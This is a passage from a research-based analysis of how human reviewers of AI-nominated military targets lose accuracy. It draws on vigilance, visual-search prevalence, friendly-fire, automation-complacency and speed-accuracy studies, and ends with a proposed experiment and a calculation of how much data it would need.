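Neubauer and colleagues ran a simulated collision task at 5 and 30 events a minute. Detections declined about equally at both rates. Blood flowed faster in the brains of the 30-event group, but it slowed over the session at about the same rate in both groups, on both sides of the brain. If the 30-event group had been using up its mental resources sooner, its blood flow should have slowed more steeply.

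The experiment was small, but neither of its two independent checks showed a steeper decline. A faster stream may have made people work harder throughout without tiring them any sooner.

### Detection that leads to action

Vigilance may also depend on what people do after they detect something. In 2005, Gunn and colleagues reported that people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of about 32 minutes. In a follow-up two years later, Parsons and colleagues let people use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared.

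This fits the idea that much of the vigilance decrement comes from disengagement, since acting on what you see is more interesting than only reporting it. Target review also leads to action, which might help keep reviewers alert, but the action follows when they approve a nomination. When they catch a mistake, which is the signal they are there to find, nothing happens. It is unknown whether the benefit would carry over to catching mistakes.

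### Why do the results conflict?

The simulations differ in several ways at once, as the next table shows.

| Simulation | Events per minute | Longest unbroken stretch | Effect of a faster stream | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank images with software advice | 0.5 | 120 minutes | Not tested | Worse after 45 minutes with poorer software, then recovery |
| Abich and colleagues, street video | 15, 30 or 60 | Five 6-minute blocks | More detections | Not tested |
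| Abich and colleagues, map | 6, 12 or 24 | Five 6-minute blocks | Fewer detections at 24 | Not tested |
| Neubauer and colleagues | 5 or 30 | 40 minutes | No difference | Similar decline at both rates |
| Kelley and colleagues, first day | 4 or 19 | 120 minutes | Little difference at first, possibly better later | Decline found only at 4 |

The type of task clearly matters, as the 1995 meta-analysis also suggested, but it doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, since two of these experiments used map symbols and still reached opposite findings. Participants in one couldn't keep up with 24 changes a minute, while soldiers in the other handled 19 events a minute with about 91 percent accuracy.

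A better explanation may be how much a person has to do for each event before the next one arrives, which can make the same event rate comfortable in one task and impossible in another. In the collision task, people had to press a key only for a signal, and at 30 events a minute most displays needed no response. On the robot's map, participants had to respond to every change by choosing one of three buttons. In the street video, people probably stayed in view for a while as the robot drove towards them, so participants could look again.

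The length of the test matters too. A six-minute test can show that a stream is too fast, but it ends before boredom sets in. In Kelley and colleagues' study, the soldiers were about equally accurate at both rates for the first 15 minutes, and the slow stream seemed to be a problem only after that. The same reviewer could make both kinds of error on one shift, from haste when nominations arrive in a rush and from inattention during a long quiet spell.

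Multitasking can also help or hurt performance. Switching tasks may relieve a tired reviewer, which may be one reason performance on the tank task held up longer than usual. But in the overload experiment, many side tasks took time and attention away from the images. Combining the two robot tasks hurt performance on both.

No participants were tested as members of a trained drone or targeting crew. Most were students or other volunteers, and the soldiers had not been chosen for experience with drones. Experience probably matters. In Lin's experiment, students who were better at action video games were more accurate on the tank images. Men were more accurate on average, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for gaming experience. A trained analyst should start out better than these students at telling targets from non-targets and might cope better with a fast stream.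 It is less clear that training would prevent boredom in a slow one. Simulations also cannot reproduce a real crew's knowledge that its mistakes can kill people.

Event rates are the most serious obstacle to applying these results. Among the simulations that compared event rates, the slowest stream was 4 events a minute, three times the Maven officer's best pace with the software. The tank simulation showed 60 images in two hours, which matches the officer's pace without the software. Repeating it with 160 images in the same time would test almost exactly the change the officer described.

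## What changes when the machine has already picked the targets?

In Mackworth's clock test, people responded only to the pointer's rare skips. A reviewer of fairly accurate nominations usually answers "approve" and rarely refuses.

Cain's slides *Vigilance decrement*, which cover airport screening, describe the decrement as an increase in "default" responses. A reviewer's default is to authorize a strike, so experiments in which "yes" is the common answer may be a better guide to target review than the classic watch-keeping tasks.

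### When nearly everything is a target

In visual search research, a target's prevalence is the share of displays that contain it. The target is usually a weapon in a bag or a letter among other letters, and the observer reports whether it is present. If "present" corresponds to approving a strike, a false alarm in these experiments corresponds to a miss in review, where the reviewer approves a mistaken nomination.

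In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gave people a simulated baggage search in which 98 percent of bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as they would if observers had become too ready to say "present". But their "present" responses were no faster than usual, so they were not rushing out the common answer. Their rare "absent" responses were much slower.

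In a second experiment, target prevalence rose and fell over 1,000 trials. People's decision criterion and the time they took to say "absent" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity (d′) did not. By this account, a reviewer who sees almost nothing but valid targets can still tell good nominations from bad ones, but needs stronger evidence to reject one.

Slow refusals could matter when nominations expire. An observer checking a bag for weapons can answer as soon as they see one, but has to search the whole bag before concluding that it holds none. If refusing a target also takes longer than approving it, a deadline will cut off more refusals than approvals. Under management by exception, the strike then goes ahead because nobody refused it in time.

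A short look also makes people rely more on what they expect to see. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or press a button to say it was there even though they had not found it. They used the button more when the search was difficult and when targets were common.

*Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) measured this kind of guessing with an eye tracker. Students looked for a T among 24 letter-like shapes. On some trials the display vanished after 5 or 10 fixations (pauses of the eye), and on others it stayed until they answered. The table shows how often they said "present" when there was no T.

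| Prevalence | 5 fixations | 10 fixations | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 34% | 22% | 6% |
| 90% | 68% | 61% | 23% |

The bottom row matches a stream in which 10 percent of nominations are invalid. The students wrongly said "present" on about a quarter of the empty displays when they could look for as long as they wanted, and on about two-thirds when they had only a brief look.

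Those guesses were sensible. After 5 fixations, the students had inspected only about 3 of the 24 shapes. If they had not found the T in a block with 90 percent prevalence, there was still about an 89 percent chance that it was in the display, so always guessing "present" would have made them right most often. A reviewer who reasons the same way after a glance will also be right most of the time, but will approve nearly every invalid nomination.

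High prevalence does not always have this effect. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants detected rare targets more slowly and missed them more often, but they did not make more false alarms when targets were common. They made only a few false alarms per session, so a floor effect may have hidden part of a difference, though the researchers doubted it could have hidden all of it.

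### Looking for the flaw instead

If a reviewer is looking for a reason to refuse, such as a playground beside the supposed barracks, the thing to find is rare, and the much larger literature on rare targets applies. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with rare targets (1 to 30 percent of displays) and one with targets in about half the displays.

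When targets were rare, observers became much more reluctant to report them. The average shift in criterion was 1.8 standard deviations, while the average change in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

When most of the nominated targets are valid, the reviewer's criterion should shift towards approval, whether the reviewer is looking for valid targets or for flaws. But this may depend on whether reviewers find out when they are wrong.

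In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50 to 10 percent. People who were told after every answer whether they were right began to call fewer ambiguous dots blue, while people who got no feedback called more of them blue.

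Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms instead. A targeting reviewer who never learns the outcome might therefore become more suspicious as invalid nominations become rarer, contrary to what most search experiments would lead us to expect.

There are two reasons not to count on that. First, when Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with feedback kept their strict cut-off after it stopped, and the reverse shift did not appear. A reviewer who trains with feedback on mostly valid nominations might bring the same reluctance to refuse into the job. Second, Caruso and colleagues report that in more realistic searches, for road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the usual shift but did not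 reliably reverse it.

### Withholding the usual response

A habitual response can be hard to stop even when a person knows the rule. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, digits appear one at a time, and people respond to every digit except 3. About 89 percent of the digits require a response, and people get into a rhythm and often respond to the 3 as well.

Wilson, Head and Helton (2013), in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, turned this into a shooting exercise. Thirteen adults with little firearms experience each stood in a hallway with a laser gun. Every four seconds, an armed research assistant stepped into a doorway for about a second and a half. A backwards cap meant a foe and a forwards cap meant a friend. Each participant did one 12-minute session with 89 percent foes and another with 11 percent.

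Participants shot 33 percent of the friends (6 or 7 out of about 20) when most people were foes, and 1 percent (1 or 2 out of about 160) when most were friends. They also fired about 0.14 seconds sooner when foes were common, and the participants who fired fastest shot the most friends.

If the friend is the signal and withholding fire is the correct response, these averages give a d′ of about 4.7 when foes were rare and 2.8 when they were common. Rates of 1 percent make both figures imprecise, but rounding can't explain so large a gap. Wolfe and Van Wert, by contrast, found that prevalence shifted the criterion but not d′. Speed is a likely reason for the difference, since people who fire sooner have had less time to see the cap. But measured d′ would also fall if participants sometimes fired without registering the cap at all.

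Researchers disagree about why people in withheld-response tasks respond when they shouldn't. Some think people are briefly unaware of what is in front of them. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, favor the explanation that people are too ready to respond. The cause matters for prevention, because a clearer display would not help a reviewer who has already seen the problem and clicks "approve" out of habit.

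*Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) reports a more realistic follow-up, in which students cleared nine zones on one floor of a building where 11, 50 or 89 percent of the people were foes. Participants shot friends at about the same rate in the 11 and 50 percent conditions, and more often in the 89 percent condition. The analysis covered only seven students, each of whom met about four friends in the 89 percent condition, so the result is suggestive at best.

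In his doctoral thesis, *Friendly fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, Wilson (2015) found across six experiments that these errors seemed to rise markedly once foes made up more than two-thirds of the people encountered. When 10 or 20 percent of nominations are invalid, the share of valid targets is well above that threshold. Wilson also suggests that a response may be harder to withhold when it is physically easier to make, as it often is with automated weapons, and approving a nomination may take only a click.

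According to Edgar (2020), in *Real life does not always get in the way*, people doing withheld-response tasks often respond faster and make more wrong responses as the session goes on. Baggage screeners and mammogram readers also sped up, but they usually answered that nothing was wrong.

The evidence on pace is much weaker. Wilson and colleagues' 13 participants also did the digit task, which ran at about 52 events a minute, compared with 15 in the shooting task. They responded wrongly to 55 percent of the 3s and shot 33 percent of the friends, but the tasks differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of rate.

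The main objection to applying this to target review is that a reviewer usually has longer than a second and a half. Even the 20 seconds reported for Lavender is ample time to stop a habitual movement. A habitual slip is more plausible at the final click, especially after a long run of approvals. If that is the problem, letting reviewers undo their last answer could help. In one search experiment, observers who could do this caught many of their own mistakes.

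Trained soldiers might also do better than students. *Examining cognition in action*, a 2025 study of soldiers, compared laboratory tests of attention, including the withheld-response task, with shooting drills in augmented reality. It found that such tests can predict performance in the drills. That could help an army choose reviewers, but comparing soldiers with one another does not show how any one soldier's performance changes over a shift.

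### When the software is usually right

In the search and shooting experiments, people judged the evidence without help from software. A reviewer also knows the software's conclusion, and may check less carefully if the software has been right many times in a row, which researchers call complacency.

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people supervise an automated system and notice when it failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing failures.

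This happened only when they also had other tasks. When monitoring the system was their only job, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that reviewers in a targeting cell should have fewer side tasks. It also agrees with the drone simulation, in which busier students did worse on the same number of images.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, whether they had a simple task or several tasks at once. People with one complex task noticed it equally well in both periods.

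This experiment comes closer than most to testing what happens to reviewers over a shift, because it measured detection of a machine's mistake both early and late. People with a single complex task did not get worse, which is encouraging because careful target review can be that sort of task. But half an hour is short, and these people were watching for a malfunction instead of approving items one by one. We also can't tell from a count of how many people noticed one failure whether the others looked and misjudged it or didn't look.

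People can grow more skeptical of automation over time instead of complacent. Students in the two-hour weapon-release simulation came to agree with the software less, perhaps because they had seen so many of its mistakes. A reviewer whose software is nearly always right has less reason to stop relying on it.

### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgment when a machine disagrees. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

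The robot's feedback was random, though participants did not know this. When it contradicted them, they changed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 percent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

If people were as accurate before the robot disagreed as they were overall, these averages imply that those who had been right kept their answer about 47 percent of the time in the first experiment and about 30 percent in the second. A reviewer who would have caught 8 of 10 invalid nominations alone would reject only 2 to 4 of them if they kept correct answers at those rates.

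That is probably too pessimistic. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the target as a civilian, which corresponds to catching a bad nomination. They were also more likely to keep their first answer when they felt confident. The task gave them little basis for confidence because they could not look at the symbols again, whereas a reviewer can usually keep examining the image.

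Deferring also makes more sense when the advice is good. Suppose a reviewer alone is right 72 percent of the time, the software is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the software will be right in nearly four cases out of five. As in the overload simulation, a reviewer who always deferred would make fewer mistakes overall but catch none of the software's.

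Holbrook and colleagues' participants also had an advantage over most target reviewers, because they made up their own minds before they heard from the robot. When a machine nominates targets, its recommendation comes first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that deliberating before the advice appears might reduce overtrust, but a reviewer can't form an independent opinion about a target that is already in a box labeled "enemy".

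The experiments had only 12 trials each, and the researchers varied neither the pace nor the time on task. The results show that people can defer too much from the start, even without fatigue. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 ethics paper, argues that if a drone's AI rapidly gave a pilot a list of targets, the pilot might overlook an illegitimate one in the rush. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

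### More sensors or a lower cutoff

The harm from a growing stream of nominations also depends on where the extra ones come from. If an army adds drones and cameras and the new scenes are much like the old ones, the share of invalid nominations should stay about the same. If it keeps the same sensors but lowers the confidence score a detection needs to become a nomination, a larger share will be invalid.

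The table shows what each change does if the reviewer goes on rejecting 10 percent of valid nominations.

| Nominations | Share invalid | Hit rate | Invalid nominations approved | Invalid share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.80 | 2 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 4 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 10% | 0.80 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 20% | 0.80 | 12 | 5.3% |
| 300 | 20% | 0.60 | 24 | 10.0% |

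With 100 nominations, a serious fall in the reviewer's hit rate doubles the invalid approvals from 2 to 4. With 300 nominations from a lower cutoff, a reviewer whose hit rate has not fallen approves 12 invalid nominations. Having more and weaker nominations therefore does more harm than the fall in the hit rate. It also makes any such fall more harmful, because the same fall adds 12 invalid approvals instead of 2.

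Hiring more reviewers would not prevent most of this. If three people shared the 300 nominations, each would work at the original pace and might keep a hit rate of 0.80, but together they would still approve 12 invalid targets.

The 20 percent average also understates the error rate among the extra nominations. If the original 100 are still in the stream, 50 of the 200 added by the lower cutoff are invalid, or 25 percent. The case for admitting them is that the other 150 are valid targets that the software would otherwise have left out. Whether that justifies 10 more invalid approvals depends on the value of those targets and the harm of the invalid strikes, and improving the reviewer's vigilance does not settle that question.

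The hit rate might change from 0.80 even if the reviewer stays alert. Invalid nominations are more common in a weaker stream, so the reviewer has reason to refuse more readily. If the early-shift reviewer followed the earlier rule for placing the criterion, with the same d′ and the same stakes, the hit rate would rise to about 0.89. The reviewer would approve about 7 invalid nominations instead of 12, and reject about 44 valid ones instead of 24. But a reviewer who doesn't know that the cutoff has changed may be slow to adjust.

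The weaker nominations may also be harder or easier to judge. Software often has low confidence in a blurred or half-hidden object, and a person may find the same object difficult. But the software might nominate something a person can easily see is not a target, such as a water tank. The hit rate would fall in the first case and rise in the second, so a cell that lowers its cutoff needs to measure its reviewers' performance again.

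Suppose instead that better software cut the invalid share to 2 percent. The search and automation studies give good reason to fear that reviewers would then reject too few nominations and check too lightly. But even a reviewer who approved every nomination would let through only 2 invalid targets per 100 nominations, the same number as the attentive reviewer with the original software.

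## How can hurried review be told apart from decline over a shift?

In many vigilance experiments, each item stays on the screen for a short, fixed time, so a faster stream only shortens the gaps between items. In target review, a faster stream can also reduce the time a reviewer spends on each nomination. The reviewer may then approve more invalid nominations because of haste, even with no loss of vigilance. The two problems need different remedies, since rest does little for a reviewer who returns to the same hurried pace.

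### When does a faster stream cut review time?

A reviewer who takes 45 seconds over each nomination, as the Maven officer reportedly did, can handle at most 80 an hour. If arrivals rise from 40 an hour to 60, the reviewer has less idle time but can still give each nomination 45 seconds. At 100 an hour, either the backlog grows by 20 every hour, reaching 160 nominations (two hours' work) by the end of an eight-hour shift, or review time drops to 36 seconds.

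The pressure starts before that point if nominations arrive irregularly. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator whose tasks arrive at random, at a steady average rate. If each task takes exactly 45 seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer gets to a nomination:

average wait = 45 × u ÷ [2 × (1 − u)] seconds

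Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 60 nominations an hour, u is 0.75 and the average wait is just over a minute. The wait rises to nearly three and a half minutes at 72 an hour and about seven at 76. If nominations expired after 20 seconds, as in the two-hour drone simulation, a reviewer would have to hurry or lose many of them even at 60 an hour.

*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, 2010) treats pending tasks as losing value while they wait, even without a deadline, so the operator has to weigh a better decision on the current task against that loss. In the 2022 model, the operator can also work less carefully or skip tasks, which stops the queue from growing without limit. The designer should ideally control arrivals so that skipping is never the best choice. A targeting reviewer can clear a queue just as quickly by approving nominations without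 looking at them.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) dates the first demonstration of this in a choice task to 1911, when people judged which of two lines was longer. The leading explanation is that people collect noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. If they stop sooner, the noise has less time to average out.

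*Knowing When to Move* (2026) gives the usual equation for this process:

dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence collected so far, v is the average speed at which it builds up, and σ is the size of the random noise, dW. Suppose evidence from an invalid nomination drifts upwards at speed v and evidence from a valid one drifts downwards at the same speed. After t seconds, the two averages are 2vt apart. The noise has a standard deviation of σ√t, because independent random errors partly cancel out. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the sensitivity:

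d′ = (2v ÷ σ) × √t

Cutting the viewing time from 60 seconds to 20 therefore multiplies d′ by √(20 ÷ 60), or 0.58. If the early-shift reviewer's d′ of 2.12 came from 60-second reviews, it would fall to about 1.22. With the same criterion, the reviewer would approve between 3 and 4 of the 10 invalid nominations instead of 2, and reject about 18 of the 90 valid ones instead of 9. Cutting the time from 45 seconds to 36 would lower d′ much less, multiplying it by 0.89.

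The Maven officer's reported time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds. If the officer spent all of that time examining evidence rather than gathering it, the change would reduce d′ to 61% of its earlier value.

### Why image search is different

The square-root rule assumes that every moment brings new evidence. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* explains that this is a fair assumption for judging a cloud of moving dots, where the samples of evidence are effectively independent. It is a poor assumption for a photograph, because a second look at a blurred gun barrel will show the same blur.

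Accuracy therefore tends to level off. Heitz notes that researchers commonly fit such data with an exponential approach to a limit. Ignoring the short delay before any evidence arrives, the equation for sensitivity is:

d′ = A × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

A is the highest sensitivity the reviewer can reach with that image, and τ determines how long the reviewer takes to get close to it. If τ is 10 seconds, cutting the viewing time from 60 seconds to 20 multiplies d′ by 0.87. If τ is 60 seconds, the same cut multiplies d′ by 0.45. The square-root rule can therefore overstate or understate the loss of sensitivity.

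In *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, Liechty (2019) measured this curve by showing people simulated baggage images for between a quarter of a second and three seconds and asking whether each bag contained a knife. When software pointed to a likely location and was right 90 percent of the time, performance leveled off higher than it did without help, but people didn't reach that level any faster. When the software was right only 60 percent of the time, the benefit disappeared. A box around a nominated vehicle might help a reviewer judge that vehicle, but it wouldn't help them find a playground outside the box.

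### What do time limits do?

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) compared two time limits. It analyzed data from 45 novices who searched X-ray images of bags for a gun or knife. Half the bags contained one. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only the part under a small window that they moved with the mouse.

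| | 5-second limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Sensitivity (dₐ) | 1.96 | 2.81 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 3.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

Halving the time limit multiplied sensitivity by 0.70, close to the 0.71 that the square-root rule predicts. The match is partly luck, because people often answered before the limit. The time they actually used fell by only a third, for which the rule predicts 0.82.

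The shorter limit increased misses more than false alarms, and people wanted more evidence before reporting a threat. However, an unanswered image counted as "no threat", so some of this change could come from people running out of time. On bags without a threat, people with the shorter limit uncovered the image faster but searched less of it.

In El Iskandarani and Riggs (2026), *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, 39 students looked for objects in a virtual living room. A three-second limit reduced accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Among searches completed within three seconds, those under the limit were no quicker than those without one. The limit seems to have reduced accuracy mainly by cutting off the difficult searches. A deadline on reviews could likewise cut off slow refusals.

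*Rapid Screening of Tactical Imagery as a Function of Display Time* (Thomas and Sadacca, 1967) reports a US Army experiment in which 63 trainee image interpreters were asked to circle every area of military activity in aerial photographs. Each photograph was shown for between 5 and 30 seconds. The trainees found about 11 percent of the areas in 5 seconds and 19 percent in 30. They also made more incorrect marks in 30 seconds, so the share of marks that were correct was about 44 percent at both display times. Because the trainees were finding targets themselves, which is the software's job in machine-nominated review, the results are better evidence about searching a wide scene than about checking an object the software has already boxed.

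Professionals can also make more errors when they hurry. In a small experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans at their normal speed and 12 similar ones twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) reports a two-year study at a London hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. The results may not conflict, because a doctor who works quickly by choice may be skilled or have easy cases, while the radiologists in the experiment had to double their pace.

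Hurry can also change how much people rely on software. In a simulated drone task, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that people under time pressure depended more on the automation. This improved overall performance when the automation was highly reliable and worsened it otherwise. Rieger and colleagues found no such increase with an aid that was right 85 percent of the time, perhaps because people did better without the aid.

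### What hurry and declining vigilance predict

The simplest versions of the two explanations make different predictions about d′.

| Situation | Hurry alone | Vigilance decrement alone |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes at a fast pace | Already low | Normal |
| Several hours at the same pace | No further loss | Lower |
| More time for each nomination, but no rest | Recovers at once | Stays low |
| Rest, then the same pace | Stays low | Recovers |

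The last test can go wrong in a working cell. Suppose nominations arrive at 60 an hour, the reviewer can handle 80, and nobody covers a 20-minute break. The reviewer returns to 20 waiting nominations and needs an hour to clear the backlog. If they rush, the break may appear not to have helped.

Earlier studies used feedback to distinguish a loss of effort from a loss of capacity, but encouragement is no better as a test for hurry, because incentives can offset that too. In the virtual living room, offering points for finding an object raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points under the time limit and made no significant difference without one.

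Hurry and decline are hardest to tell apart when a tired reviewer chooses to hurry. In *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues (2024) had 695 people search simulated baggage for 20 or 30 minutes. Over time, people answered faster and more often said that no target was there, much as professional screeners do. A loss of this kind grows over the shift, as a vigilance decrement does, but at least part of it may come from shorter looks, and allowing more time won't help reviewers who don't use it.

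Recording how long each decision takes would help to separate hurry from decline. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out that people who start to favor speed seem less able if we look only at their accuracy, and more able if we look only at their response times. Decision models use both measures to estimate the quality of the evidence separately from the decision threshold, which is the amount of evidence a person wants before answering. A tired reviewer who had only started to hurry would show a lower threshold, while one who had become worse at reading the images would show lower evidence quality.

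*Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) tests a version in which both estimates can change during a session. People alternated between instructions to be fast and to be accurate, and the estimated threshold was generally higher under the accuracy instructions, as expected. But the estimated quality of the evidence was also slightly higher under the speed instructions, so the model may not fully separate the two. Psychologists also developed these models mainly for decisions that take about a second, so the models may not fit a 45-second review in which someone checks a map, then a photograph, then a list of protected sites.

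### An experiment that would separate them

A better approach is to control the viewing time. Each reviewer could work full eight-hour shifts under four conditions, on different days and in an order that varies between reviewers. Nominations would arrive at 30 or 80 an hour, the two rates the Maven officer reported. Each nomination would stay on the screen for exactly 20 or 40 seconds, and the reviewer would answer when it disappeared. The table shows the total viewing time in each hour.

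| Arrival rate | 20 seconds each | 40 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80 an hour | 27 minutes | 53 minutes |

If too little viewing time is the problem, reviewers will have a lower d′ with 20 seconds than with 40, from the first block onwards and at both arrival rates. If vigilance declines, d′ will fall over the shift even with 40 seconds. If a faster stream speeds up that decline, d′ will fall more steeply at 80 an hour than at 30 with the same viewing time.

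Reviewers in the condition with 30 nominations for 40 seconds each and those in the condition with 80 for 20 seconds each spend fairly similar total time looking, but the second group judges far more events. A much steeper decline in the second group would suggest that the number of events matters more than the time spent looking.

A fifth condition would let reviewers move on whenever they liked, with nominations arriving at 80 an hour. If they spent less and less time on each nomination, and lost more sensitivity than with a fixed viewing time of 40 seconds, the extra loss would probably come from choosing to hurry. Near the end of some shifts, the experimenters could also lengthen the viewing time without giving a break, or give a break and keep the viewing time the same.

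The experimenters would need to know the right answer for every nomination. About 10 percent of nominations should be invalid in every condition, so that changing the speed of the stream doesn't also change how common the machine's errors are. These errors should range from subtle to glaring, and other reviewers should grade their difficulty beforehand. Missed glaring errors would reveal lapses in attention, which can happen however long an image stays on the screen. Each reviewer should see the images in a different random order. Otherwise a difficult batch late in a session could look like fatigue, as may have happened in the two-hour drone simulation.

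### How many planted nominations?

Whether in this experiment or with nominations planted in a working cell, d′ is only as precise as the number of known answers allows. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give an approximate formula for the variance of d′:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ [Nₛ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [Nₙ × φ(z(F))²]

Nₛ is the number of invalid nominations, Nₙ is the number of valid ones, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the early-shift reviewer, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the variance is about 2.04 ÷ Nₛ + 2.92 ÷ Nₙ. Its square root is the standard error. The table shows the range that would contain about 95 percent of estimates if the reviewer's true d′ were 2.12.

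| Invalid nominations in a block | Valid nominations | Standard error of d′ | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 0.54 | 1.05 to 3.19 |
| 25 | 225 | 0.31 | 1.52 to 2.72 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.22 | 1.69 to 2.55 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.15 | 1.82 to 2.42 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.11 | 1.91 to 2.33 |

The first row covers one hour of work at 80 nominations an hour. That can't reliably track one person, because d′ could seem to halve by chance. A usable estimate needs at least 50 invalid nominations per block, and preferably 100. Adding valid nominations hardly helps, since with 50 invalid ones, even an unlimited number of valid ones would reduce the standard error only from 0.22 to 0.20.

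Detecting a change takes more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in one reviewer's d′ between two blocks, each block would need about 200 invalid nominations. If 10 percent of nominations are invalid, each block would need 2,000 nominations, which would take 25 hours to review. Raising the share of invalid nominations would shorten the blocks, but it would also change the reviewer's criterion and make the task less like the real job.

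The practical solution is to combine data from many shifts and reviewers. Suppose each block lasts two hours, each person works five shifts per condition, and the true size of the change varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. About nine reviewers would then be enough to detect an average fall of 20 percent in d′ at 80 nominations an hour. Testing whether d′ falls more steeply at 80 an hour than at 30 is much harder. If the extra loss were 0.21, half of that 20 percent fall, the test would need about 50 reviewers working ten shifts each.

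Small blocks can also bias the comparison. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 0.80 will catch all 8 invalid nominations about one time in six, and d′ then needs a correction. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, show that the distortion from such corrections can depend on the number of trials and task difficulty. A slow stream produces fewer nominations per hour than a fast one, so the correction could create a false difference between them. It would be safer to combine several shifts before calculating d′, using equal numbers of nominations from each condition.

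The sensitivity measure d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for targets and non-targets, and collecting more data does not correct the error when that assumption is wrong. In the simulations in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, d′ produced more false findings as the number of trials grew if the variances were unequal and the criterion differed between conditions. The rate for dₐ stayed at the expected 5 percent. Reviewers' criteria often shift over a session, so the experiment should collect a confidence rating with each decision, which makes it possible to estimate dₐ.
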